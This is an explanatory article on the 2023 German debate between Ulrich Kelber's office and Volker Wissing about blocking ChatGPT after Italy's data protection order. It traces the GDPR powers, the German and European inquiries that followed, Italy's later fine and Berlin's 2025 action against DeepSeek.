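# Ulrich Kelber, Volker Wissing and the question of blocking ChatGPT in Germany (April 2023)

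## The Italian order against ChatGPT and who could issue one in Germany

In April 2023, two German officials disagreed about whether Germany might follow Italy in blocking ChatGPT, the chatbot released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022. The office of Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, considered a block possible in principle, while Volker Wissing, the digital minister, rejected the idea and asked for European rules. Neither man could decide the matter, because the power to act against a private company such as OpenAI lay mainly with the data protection authorities of the German states.

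Kelber, a computer scientist and Social Democrat (SPD), had represented Bonn in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before he became Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information in January 2019. Wissing, a lawyer who then belonged to the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), had been federal minister for digital affairs and transport since December 2021. His ministry helped shape digital policy and Germany's position on new EU laws, but it had no authority over data protection supervisors.

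### From the data leak to the order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline that day. It later said the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, who were active during a nine-hour window. According to OpenAI's statement, which the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier quotes in Verfassungsblog's *Squaring the Circle* (2023), these details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but never full card numbers. OpenAI emailed everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian case with a fine.

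Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the leak. Its legal yardstick was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that since 2018 has governed any use of data about identifiable people. On 30 March it issued order no. 112, which an unofficial English translation renders as Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023). The order rests on four objections:

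- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI reserved the service for people aged 13 and over but did not check anyone's age, which exposed younger children to unsuitable answers.

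The leak prompted the inquiry but is not among these findings. All four concern how ChatGPT normally worked, so OpenAI could not have resolved them by fixing the bug, which it had already done on 20 March.

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone, under an urgent procedure. Il Foglio (2023) explained that such a measure lapses unless the authority's full panel of four confirms it within a month. The panel confirmed Stanzione's order on 8 April. The public learned of the order on 31 March, through a press release that VareseNews (2023) reprinted, so some accounts date the block to 30 March and others to 31 March.

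The order was a provisional limit on processing, the GDPR's term for collecting, storing, using or doing almost anything else with personal data. It covered the data of everyone in Italy, took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. It did not tell Italian internet providers to block the website, and DW's *ChatGPT* (2023) noted on the first day that it was unclear how the authority would carry out a nationwide ban. OpenAI blocked users in Italy itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported. If OpenAI had not complied, it could have been fined up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover.

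OpenAI's decision to shut out Italian users only partly matched the order. The order protected everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose names appeared on web pages in the training data. Shutting out users did nothing about that data. The models continued to answer questions in other countries, presumably including questions about Italians, and the Garante did not object to this in its next decision.

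### The conditions and the return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April. The two sides spoke by video on 5 April, and OpenAI followed up with letters on 6 and 7 April, in which it also asked the Garante to lift the order. In response, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. Once OpenAI had carried out those seven, the Garante would suspend the limit on processing. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so.

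| Objection of 30 March | What the Garante required by 30 April | What OpenAI reported on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| No information | A public notice on training and on people's rights, with a link that users see before they register | A privacy policy and help pages on training, with links on the home, login and registration pages |
| No legal basis for training | For users' data, consent or "legitimate interest" in place of contract; tools with which users and non-users can object | Legitimate interest as the basis; forms for objecting and for opting out of training |
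| Inaccurate data | A tool for correcting false data or, where that is technically impossible, erasing it | A form for erasure; continued research on correction, with requests by form or email in the meantime |
| No age checks | An age gate that keeps out minors on the basis of their stated age | No accounts for under-13s; users aged 13 to 17 confirm that a parent has agreed |

Legitimate interest is the GDPR ground that lets a company use people's data without their consent, provided that their interests do not outweigh its own. In its press release of 12 April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the Garante told OpenAI to choose between legitimate interest and consent, and kept the right to examine the choice afterwards. It did not rule that OpenAI met the test for legitimate interest.

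The Italian news agency ANSA reported in *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) that access returned the same day, 28 April. The block had lasted about four weeks. The Garante accepted less than its conditions literally required on two points. OpenAI still could not reliably correct its models' output about people, and teenagers could get in by declaring that a parent had agreed. Two measures were also outstanding: an information campaign in the Italian media, due by 15 May, and a plan for real age verification, due by 31 May. For the campaign, OpenAI placed newspaper notices without first agreeing their content, and the Garante objected strongly on 18 May.

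It was doubtful from the start whether the four objections could be fully remedied. Writing on 7 April, before the Garante set its conditions, Ruschemeier thought the age checks would be the easiest to fix. She considered it practically impossible to identify and inform everyone whose data from the internet had been used to train a model. She also found legitimate interest unconvincing as a legal basis, since people who post something online do not expect a company to train a commercial model on it. She may have been too strict about informing people. When a company obtains data from third parties, Article 14 of the GDPR allows a public notice if informing each person would take disproportionate effort, and the Garante asked for such a notice. Whether legitimate interest could justify the training was the central question, and it was still undecided when the service returned.

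### The powers behind the order

The Garante acted under the GDPR and needed no special Italian law on AI. CNPD's *CHAPTER VI*, an English text of the relevant part of the GDPR from Luxembourg's data protection authority, lists the powers of every national data protection authority in the EU. Article 58(2) gives them ten corrective powers, from warnings and reprimands to fines. On 30 March the Garante used point (f), which allows an authority "to impose a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". On 11 April it moved to the milder point (d), an order to bring processing into line with the law in a specified manner and within a specified period. The company can challenge either kind of order in court.

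Under Article 52, members of a supervisory authority may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody, and under Article 53 a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions of the job. A German minister could therefore criticise a block or work to change the law, but he could not order or forbid a block.

Articles 55 and 56 determine which country's authority can act. Under Article 55, each authority is competent on the territory of its own member state. If a company has a main or single establishment in the EU, Article 56 makes that country's authority the lead authority for cross-border processing and the company's sole point of contact. Other authorities can still handle cases that substantially affect people only in their own country, unless the lead authority takes them over. In March 2023 OpenAI was still setting up an Irish subsidiary.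 It reported the leak to the Irish authority on 23 March and later argued that it had believed the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Garante rejected this argument. It found that OpenAI had no main or single establishment in the EU at the time, so Article 56 did not apply and Italy was competent in its own right. By the same reasoning, every other member state was also competent, including Germany.

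### A German order, worked through

BfDI's *Competence of the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* explains that Germany divides this competence between federal and state authorities. The federal commissioner supervises the federation's public bodies under Section 9 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which GUARDINT reproduces. In an activity report to the Bundestag, the commissioner listed 535 tax offices and 149 social insurance institutions among the bodies under supervision, along with postal and telecommunications providers. FIM-Portal's *Datenschutzbeschwerde bei der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* explains that citizens take complaints about the customs service or the federal police to the federal commissioner. OpenAI was neither a federal body nor a telecommunications provider, and the authorities of the sixteen states are responsible for most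 other private companies.

In April 2023, a German order against OpenAI like the Italian one would have had to come from a state authority. Kelber could have acted within his own jurisdiction, for instance by prohibiting a federal agency from entering citizens' data into ChatGPT. The Data Protection Conference (DSK), in which the federal and state authorities coordinate, could have agreed on a common position but could not have issued the order for them.

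The state authority would have addressed its order to the American company as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It would have needed its own findings. These were plausible, since OpenAI offered much the same service under much the same privacy policy in both countries, and three of the four Italian objections (information, legal basis, accuracy) were not specific to Italy. The authority would also have had to show that a ban was proportionate when Article 58 offered milder measures. That would have been harder after 11 April, when the Garante had shown that OpenAI would make changes in return for access. OpenAI could have challenged the order in an administrative court, which under German procedural law normally suspends an order unless the authority has declared it immediately enforceable.

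It is less certain how far one state's order would have reached. The GDPR refers only to the territory of the member state. On a cautious reading, an order from Hamburg, for example, would have protected only people in Hamburg, and a nationwide block would have required sixteen parallel orders. But German constitutional doctrine accepts that a state's administrative act under federal law can take effect nationwide, so a broader reading is also possible. No German authority issued such an order in 2023, and no court had to decide the question. Providers can tell fairly well which country a user is in, but not reliably which German state, so if OpenAI had chosen to comply with an order from Hamburg, it might well have withdrawn from all of Germany, even though Hamburg perhaps had no power to order a national block.

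### The open letter on a pause

On 22 March 2023, barely a week before the Italian order, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter that soon became linked with the order. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of a flood of propaganda, lost jobs and machines that people might no longer be able to control, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one. A paper in the records of Italy's Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, later described the signatories as a thousand figures from big tech. They included Elon Musk, but also academics such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

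Daily Compass' *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, an Italian commentary of 3 April that welcomed the Garante's action, mentioned the letter as a sign that others were worried too. However, the letter concerned models that did not yet exist, while the Garante's order concerned a service already in use and the data of people in one country. OpenAI could have followed the letter in full and still run ChatGPT everywhere, on GPT-3.5 in the free version and GPT-4 in the paid one. The order left the company free to train a stronger model in the United States if it kept to the limit on Italian data.

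The Italian order also had a legal basis, whereas no European authority in March 2023 had the power to impose the pause the signatories wanted. They asked for time to work out rules they believed were missing, while the Garante applied a law that had been in force for five years. Il Foglio read the order as a reminder that Europe already regulated AI through data protection. The pause would have ended after a fixed period or once new safety rules were ready, but OpenAI could end the block by changing its notices, forms and age checks, and did so within a month.

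## What Kelber's office and Wissing said, April to June 2023

### The Handelsblatt statement of 3 April

On 3 April, the day OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, the business newspaper Handelsblatt published comments from Kelber's office on the Italian order. In Reuters' English summary, which VOA carried, the office said, "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany." According to Reuters, Kelber added that this would fall under state jurisdiction and that Germany had asked Italy for further information. He did not outline any plans to block ChatGPT in Germany.

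Readers outside Germany could easily misunderstand "state jurisdiction", since "state" can also mean the national government. *Germany may consider blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023), in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, referred more clearly to the data protection authorities of the federal states. On 14 April, Thuringia's data protection authority confirmed that ChatGPT was a matter for the state authorities, which were coordinating their approach in the DSK.

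Accounts differ on who spoke to Handelsblatt. Reuters and Yeni Şafak quoted Kelber himself. The Russian state broadcaster RT, in *Germany could ban ChatGPT* (2023), attributed the sentence to his spokeswoman, and the news site Vietnam Insiders to a representative. The RT and Vietnam Insiders version is more likely to be right, even though they are the weaker sources, because journalists often shorten "a spokeswoman for the commissioner" to the commissioner's name and have little reason to invent a spokeswoman. The sentence was probably a press office's reply to a question about the law. Vietnam Insiders also reported that Germany had no current plans for a ban, while Reuters said only that Kelber had not outlined any.

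Headline writers were less careful. iTnews Asia reproduced the Reuters text under the headline *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief*, but the quoted sentence did not include the condition "if needed". The Independent's *Germany considers ChatGPT ban* mentioned neither the states' responsibility nor the absence of plans. News Central TV's *Germany Moves to Ban ChatGPT in the Same Way as Italy* went furthest, although the article noted that Kelber had outlined no such plans. The Local, an English-language news site, published a fact check on whether Germany was planning a ban and linked to it from *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023).

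It was more accurate to say that the state authorities were considering a ban than that Kelber was. Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner for Rhineland-Palatinate, told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that German authorities were thinking about AI regulation and a ban on ChatGPT, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In his quoted remarks, he said only that anyone who uses personal data, including for training, needs a legal basis. By 24 April the state authorities had drawn up a questionnaire for OpenAI but had not issued an order.

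Like Kelber, who had asked Italy for information, the French and Irish authorities contacted the Garante. Sweden's authority had not contacted it and had no plans for a ban. Helen Dixon, Ireland's commissioner, later warned against rushing into bans that "really aren't going to stand up", IAPP reported. She was concerned about whether a hasty measure would last, whereas German industry and Wissing objected on economic grounds.

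### The industry's reaction

The most direct criticism of Kelber came from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. In a press release of 11 April, *ChatGPT & Co.* (2023), Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, said that Kelber had started a debate about bans that was going "in the completely wrong direction". Berg wanted Germany to advance AI development and wanted workable rules for Europe and the world.

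The press release also presented a representative telephone survey of 603 German companies with at least 20 employees. None of them officially used AI text generators yet, 17% planned to, and another 23% could imagine doing so. So a block in April would have disrupted companies' plans more than their operations, although some employees may have been using ChatGPT without official approval. Both sides of the debate could find some support in the survey, in which 58% of companies expected new challenges, for example in data protection, and 74% agreed that such tools were making Germany more dependent on foreign technology companies.

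In *Open letter to the US company Open AI*, Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023) took a middle position. Stefan Brink was a former data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, Rolf Schwartmann was a professor of media law who chaired a data protection association, and Axel Voss was a Christian Democratic member of the European Parliament. They urged OpenAI to explain its products soon, so that nobody would have to ban them or fine the company or its users. In their view, OpenAI could still avert a ban by cooperating, as it was then trying to do in Italy.

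### Wissing's interview of 16 April

*WISSING-Interview* (Block and Uhlenbroich, 2023) is the minister's interview with the Sunday newspaper Bild am Sonntag. Most of it is about everyday digital services, such as registering a car online or keeping a driving licence on a phone. Only the last four questions are about AI.

Wissing expected AI to change people's lives fundamentally and for the better. He wanted Europe to regulate it sensibly "before it is too late", and said this must not take years again. He said a European legal framework should allow AI only where it was consistent with values such as democracy, transparency and neutrality. AI systems "must not manipulate us, they must support us", he said. When the interviewers said the innovation had once again come from the United States, he replied that Germany was among the leaders in AI development and that regulation should therefore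 not go too far. He also warned against leaving the field to totalitarian regimes that wanted to use AI to restrict freedom.

The interviewers then said that Italy had already regulated strictly and forbidden ChatGPT to use Italian data. Wissing answered that if every European country followed this example, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe, and Europeans would have to deal only with Chinese and American systems. He said that people would not want to give up the technology and that "a ban is the completely wrong way".

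Earlier in the interview, when asked whether Germans were too careless with their data, he had complained about data protection supervision. He said that data protection was important, but that nobody should use it as a pretext for slowing digitalisation, and that it was no longer acceptable for the authorities in each state to decide differently. He wanted to strengthen a body above them. He did not connect the complaint with ChatGPT. The state authorities were coordinating their work on ChatGPT at the time. A stronger central body would have made a nationwide block easier to order, by removing the doubt about how far one state's order applied.

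Wissing never mentioned Kelber, his office or the Handelsblatt statement. "Kelber versus Wissing" is therefore largely the press's framing of two statements made 13 days apart to different newspapers. The framing has some basis, because Wissing rejected the measure that Kelber's office had called possible, and his wording was close to Berg's attack on Kelber five days earlier.

Wissing also did not mention the development pause demanded in the March open letter. No public statement by him on the pause has come to light from these weeks, so his rejection of a ban does not show that he rejected the pause.

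In January Wissing had sounded less eager to regulate. *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI*, the federal government's March reply to members of the right-wing AfD, includes their summary of an article in the newspaper Die Zeit. According to this summary, Wissing opposed strict regulation of AI and favoured transparency and certification. He had recently visited OpenAI in the United States, where Sam Altman and his staff demonstrated ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. They told him they were working on watermarks to identify texts from their programs. Altman also said that training was very expensive, but the conversation did not cover the origin of the training data, which became central to the Garante's objections two months later.

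Wissing's position changed mainly in urgency between January and April. He supported transparency both times, and in April he still warned against excessive rules. But he now also demanded that rules come quickly and that systems respect European values. The two positions are compatible, because rules can be introduced quickly without being strict.

On the day the interview appeared, Tagesspiegel reported Wissing's call for European regulation alongside a poll in which a majority wanted stricter rules for developing AI. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, held a similar position to Wissing's on a ban.

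### Kelber before the Bundestag committee

Kelber set out his own view in written answers, BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), which he submitted two days before the Bundestag digital committee's May hearing on generative AI. The committee had asked all its witnesses about the open letter calling for a pause. Kelber agreed with the letter's calls for robust regulation, competent supervisors, transparency and liability for damage, but he did not share the fear that people could not reliably control AI systems, because he thought regulation and supervision made control possible. He also doubted that a six-month moratorium would achieve much unless someone coordinated the work to be done during it.

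Kelber opposed requiring users to identify themselves as a way to protect minors, because it would make anonymous use practically impossible. The Italian Garante, by contrast, had asked OpenAI for a plan for real age verification. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since a service can check someone's age without learning their name, but Kelber was clearly more worried about the side effects.

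The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) is the verbatim record of the hearing on 24 May, where Kelber spoke by video link for about three minutes. He called the GDPR's rules a good starting point, since the authorities had to examine any AI system that processed personal data anyway. He also wanted a separate, more specialised legal framework with clear rules that would help companies bring the technology to market.

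He named several features of the planned AI Act that could help innovation. One was the regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out a new product under a supervisor's guidance. Another was the law's ranking of applications by risk, which he wanted to use to keep market barriers away from the many less critical ones. He also wanted clearer rules on liability. He complained that under data protection law everything fell on the last company in the chain, even if another had built the underlying model. Finally, he offered to have data protection authorities take on parts of AI supervision so that companies would not face two separate inspections.

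Kelber illustrated the risks with what he called a narcissistic example. He had asked ChatGPT for his own CV, and it invented almost everything except his current job. It described him as a lawyer who had been a professor's assistant, but he was a computer scientist who had worked at an AI research institution. He said the result was merely ridiculous in his case, but a similar error could hurt someone applying for a job, a flat or insurance. The Garante had raised the same problem of inaccurate personal data in March. Kelber expected that lawmakers would have to address such cases in many specialised laws, in addition to data protection and AI rules, but he did not conclude that Germany should block ChatGPT.

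The committee members asked Kelber no questions. They concentrated on the AI Act, liability, copyright, jobs and Europe's competitiveness.

### How far the two disagreed

Kelber's office had said a block was possible under existing law, while Wissing spoke about what Europe should do and which new laws it needed. Both could be right, since a block could be legal and still unwise. They also disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because Kelber's office had not recommended a block.

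In June, the federal government confirmed that it was not up to a minister to decide whether to block ChatGPT. AfD members had asked whether the government had a legal basis to block it, as "the Italian government" had done, and whether it planned to. In fact, an independent authority had acted in Italy, not the government. The federal government replied in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Bundesregierung, 2023) that the GDPR applied to OpenAI and that the competent independent data protection authorities would decide on any measures. It added that other authorities might act within their own areas of responsibility. It did not repeat Wissing's view that a ban was wrong.

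His use of the word "ban" also obscured what Italy had done. The Garante had issued a temporary order and on 12 April announced the conditions for suspending it. The interview may have taken place before then, but DW reported the conditions on 15 April, the day before the interview appeared. Someone could reasonably oppose a permanent ban and still accept a temporary block that ends once a company makes specific changes.

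The warning that Europe would be left with Chinese and American systems is also weaker than it first appears. According to one of the committee's written questions in May, almost three quarters of large foundation models, the general models on which applications such as ChatGPT run, were American, and a further 15% were Chinese. Europe already depended on these models, and one Italian order a few weeks earlier could not have caused that dependence. Witnesses at the hearing pointed to other causes. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics, mentioned American and Chinese providers' capital and infrastructure, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker stressed Europe's shortage of computing power and talent. Moreover, if every European country had followed Italy, American providers would have had to meet the same conditions before returning.

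Wissing could have made a better argument about the threat of blocks. A provider in OpenAI's position could face separate orders from every national authority, and in Germany from those of sixteen states, and these orders could take effect at once. OpenAI could survive a month without Italian users, but a young European company blocked in its home market for that long might fail. Even if no authority ever issued such an order, the possibility of one could lead founders or investors to choose another location. Voss told DW that if Europe made things too complicated, companies would develop their systems elsewhere and "use us only as a consumer country".

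Some testimony at the hearing supports this argument. Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI association and co-founder of the AI company Merantix, said that regulation and legal uncertainty were driving founders away, and that even European investors preferred American companies for this reason. Hacker noted that Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the EU, and warned that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones.

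However, Rothe and Hacker mainly criticised the drafts of the AI Act. Rothe complained that the three EU institutions had produced three completely different approaches to generative AI. Their evidence therefore applies at least as much to the European legislation Wissing wanted as to the national blocks he feared. Rothe also had a commercial interest in lighter rules. When a member asked what the AI Act's obligations would cost a company, he replied that nobody knew exactly. Catelijne Muller, head of the AI policy organisation ALLAI, rejected the idea that Europe had to hurry. She argued that people would do without a car if engineers could not build one with brakes, and that society could likewise wait until providers had dealt with the risks of generative AI.

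Kelber and Wissing held similar views on legislation. Both wanted European rules written for AI, valued transparency, and thought that excessive requirements would harm innovation. They differed more on data protection. Wissing wanted to simplify it and thought opponents of digitalisation could misuse it. Kelber wanted to base the new rules on it and asked lawmakers to prioritise citizens' rights and interests.

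This difference mattered most before a new law applied. In April, DW expected the AI Act to take effect in early 2025 at the earliest and said it was unclear whether the Act would cover ChatGPT. Voss, one of the Act's main drafters, feared that much of it would be out of date by then. In Kelber's view, data protection authorities would examine AI systems under the GDPR in the meantime. Wissing asked for faster legislation but did not explain what an authority should do until then if it found a provider breaking existing law.

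## How the German authorities examined ChatGPT instead of blocking it, 2023 to 2026

While politicians and industry argued about a ban, the German data protection authorities began a joint examination of ChatGPT. On 11 April 2023 the authority of North Rhine-Westphalia announced that the Data Protection Conference was coordinating the examination, according to *Mention of coordinated investigation into ChatGPT's data processing practices*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. Hesse's commissioner opened an investigation two days later as part of the same effort.

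Thuringia's commissioner, Lutz Hasse, explained in a press release of 14 April that the German authorities were moving more slowly than the Garante because they first needed information from OpenAI about its data sources, its algorithms and any transfer of data to third parties with commercial interests. He considered this a requirement of the rule of law and warned against hasty assessments.

His argument is stronger for a final ruling than for a provisional one. The Garante had limited the processing before hearing OpenAI. German administrative law normally requires an authority to hear a company before issuing an order against it, but allows an exception when delay would be dangerous. That exception would have been hard to justify in mid-April 2023, since OpenAI had fixed the leak weeks earlier and was already negotiating with the Garante.

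### Two rounds of questions

The conference's AI taskforce, which dated from 2019, drafted a questionnaire. The taskforce's head, Dieter Kugelmann of Rhineland-Palatinate, and other state commissioners sent it to OpenAI on 20 April, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2023* (2024), his authority's annual report. Each authority kept its own proceedings against the company, and the taskforce made sure they asked the same questions. On 24 April Marit Hansen, the commissioner for Schleswig-Holstein, told the news agency AFP that the authorities expected answers by 11 June.

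There were just over 40 questions, according to ULD's *42. Tätigkeitsbericht* (2024), the annual report of Hansen's authority. Together with the commissioners' statements, a list of topics in a Hessian parliamentary paper of August 2024 shows what they wanted to know:

- **Impact assessment:** whether OpenAI had analysed the risks to people's data, as the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, and had them under control.
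- **Legal basis:** what entitled OpenAI to process personal data.
- **Training data:** where the data came from.
- **People's rights:** whether OpenAI told people that they could see, correct or delete their data, and how they could do so.
- **Minors:** how OpenAI protected the data of children and teenagers.
- **Other matters:** data security, transfers outside the EU, and the use of ChatGPT by other services and companies.

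The questionnaire was broader than the Italian order, which had not dealt with impact assessments, transfers or other companies' use of the service.

OpenAI replied at the end of June, more than two weeks after the date Hansen had given. Kugelmann described the answers as cooperative and extensive, but ULD did not consider them sufficient for a legal assessment. In October the authorities sent a second list, with 79 questions. The questions concentrated on correction and deletion, on whether OpenAI recognised personal data during training, and on the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as health, religion and sexual orientation.

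Article 9 posed a harder problem for OpenAI than the legal basis the Garante had asked about. A company that relies on legitimate interest to process these special categories of data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as the person's explicit consent or proof that the person has manifestly made the information public. Text from the internet contains many statements about a person's illness or religion that somebody else wrote.

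In May 2024 the taskforce was still examining ChatGPT (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024). In June Oliver Stirböck, a Free Democrat in the Hessian parliament, asked the state government what it thought of OpenAI's answers. The government replied that only the independent commissioner could assess them. In November the Datenschutzkonferenz turned the taskforce into a permanent working group on AI. No published result of the ChatGPT inquiry has come to light.

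The taskforce did produce guidance for companies and public bodies on choosing and using AI applications, which the conference published in May 2024. The guidance did not focus on how models are trained, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025). OpenAI's German customers received criteria for their own conduct before anyone had settled whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. ULD advised them to start with uses that involve no personal data.

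The authorities' size may help explain this caution. The *7. Tätigkeitsbericht*, the Thuringian authority's (TLfDI) report on 2024, records 43 corrective measures that year, none of them a limit or ban on processing. The authority's fines totalled €50,840, and it described its staff as too small even for the existing complaints. Larger states have larger authorities, but any of them would have had to defend an order against OpenAI in court.

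### OpenAI's move to Ireland

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, became the controller for users' data in the European Economic Area. From then on OpenAI had a main establishment in the EU, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority.

In a cross-border case, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept a relevant and reasoned objection, the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities sit, decides the dispute. A German authority could therefore still influence a decision about ChatGPT, but it could no longer issue an ordinary order itself.

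Under an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's commissioner used this exception in May 2021 to prohibit Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. He then asked the Board for a final measure covering the whole EU, but in July the Board found the case insufficiently urgent and left it to the Irish authority. After that decision, an authority that had been sending OpenAI questionnaires for ten months would have struggled to show that action against ChatGPT had become urgent.

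In November 2023 the law firm Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023) argued that the German examination would continue even if OpenAI settled in Ireland, because it also concerned past processing, and that the German authorities would stay involved by cooperating with the lead authority. This was right for violations that had ended before the move, but the Irish authority took over the main decision on processing that continued. The German authorities had full powers against OpenAI for almost eleven months after the Italian order, and they sent their second questionnaire less than four months before that period ended.

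### What the European taskforce found

The European Data Protection Board had set up its own ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023 so that national authorities could exchange information about possible measures. German authorities, including Thuringia's, took part. In May 2024 the taskforce published an interim report that gave preliminary views and did not decide any national case.

To assess the legal basis, the taskforce divided the processing into stages: collecting training data, including by copying it from websites; preparing the data; training; handling users' inputs and the model's outputs; and training on those inputs. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, which requires that the processing be necessary and that the balance of interests favour the company. The taskforce did not say whether OpenAI passed this test. It said that safeguards could tip the balance in the company's favour,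 such as leaving out certain sources, including public social media profiles, or deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

The taskforce was firmer on accuracy. ChatGPT produces probable text, which can be biased or invented, but users are likely to take its statements about people as fact. The taskforce considered OpenAI's warnings that answers may be wrong helpful for interpreting them, but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. TLfDI pointed out that OpenAI could suppress a false statement about someone but could not correct it in the model. The Garante had accepted much the same limitation when it let ChatGPT return in April 2023.

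TLfDI also concluded that an organisation in Thuringia that uses ChatGPT with personal data needs its own legal basis, must inform the people concerned, and cannot leave the risks to individual users. In case of doubt, the inaccuracy could make the organisation's use of the system unlawful. German authorities could therefore still prohibit a particular German company or public body from using ChatGPT in certain ways, even after OpenAI's move to Ireland, but this would not remove the service from the market.

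In December 2024 the Board issued an opinion on AI models at the Irish authority's request. Kugelmann welcomed it as a step towards legal certainty, but the opinion set out criteria for examining individual systems and did not rule on any model already on the market.

### Italy's fine and the court in Rome

Italy went further than its neighbours. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December, according to a report on the case by the legal scholar Chiara (2025). The Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 leak, informed people properly or checked users' ages, and had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. According to Chiara, it also found that OpenAI had breached the principle of accuracy.

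The Garante objected that OpenAI had not settled on a legal basis before it began processing data, but did not rule that legitimate interest can never justify training. Because OpenAI had meanwhile moved to Ireland, the Garante sent its file to the Irish authority, which was to examine any ongoing violations.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times the company's revenue in Italy during the period in question, and went to court. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The annulment shows the risk a German authority would have taken with an early order, since the Italian decision was overturned even though it followed a year and a half of investigation. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's commissioner, had warned in 2023 against bans that would not last. The annulment does not by itself show that the training was lawful,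 because a court can set aside a fine for procedural reasons.

### Berlin's case against DeepSeek

A German authority came closest to blocking a chatbot in June 2025, in the case of DeepSeek. The company, based in Hangzhou, China, had become widely known that January for a chatbot that rivalled American products. Within days, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In Germany, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, took up the case.

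On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, after consulting her colleagues in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen.

Her reason was that DeepSeek sent personal data to China. The GDPR allows a company to send personal data outside the EU only if the data remain adequately protected there. The European Commission has not recognised China as offering such protection, so DeepSeek needed other safeguards, and Kamp found that it had not shown sufficient ones. She was concerned that the Chinese authorities had extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that people in the EU had no effective legal remedy against this.

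This reasoning is open to an objection. Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in February 2023, people in the EU who send their own data directly to a foreign company are not making a "transfer" in the legal sense. Kamp's case is therefore stronger where DeepSeek passed data on to other companies in China than where users only typed text into a Chinese app.

Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The article requires services that store other people's content, including app stores, to accept reports of illegal content and decide on them promptly and carefully. Such a report is not an order, but a platform that ignores it may become liable. This applies only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which is much harder for an international data transfer than for a counterfeit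 product.

Kamp could have issued a ban under the GDPR, but she had little means of enforcing it against a company in Hangzhou, whereas Apple and Google have subsidiaries in the EU and control access to most phones. Google said that it had received the report and was reviewing it, while Apple did not comment at first. It is unclear what the two companies decided. Even removing the app would not have fully blocked DeepSeek, because people could still have used its website or run its openly published models on their own computers without sending data to China.

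Nobody used this route against ChatGPT, for several reasons. It did not exist in April 2023, because the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest app stores only at the end of August, and OpenAI did not release its first ChatGPT app until May. By the time the Act applied in full, on 17 February 2024, the Irish authority had been OpenAI's lead supervisor for two days. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the Berlin authority remained competent to act against it.

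The authorities also had a weaker case against OpenAI. Kamp reported DeepSeek after reaching a conclusion about it, whereas the taskforce was still asking OpenAI questions. OpenAI answered them and had changed its service at the Garante's request.

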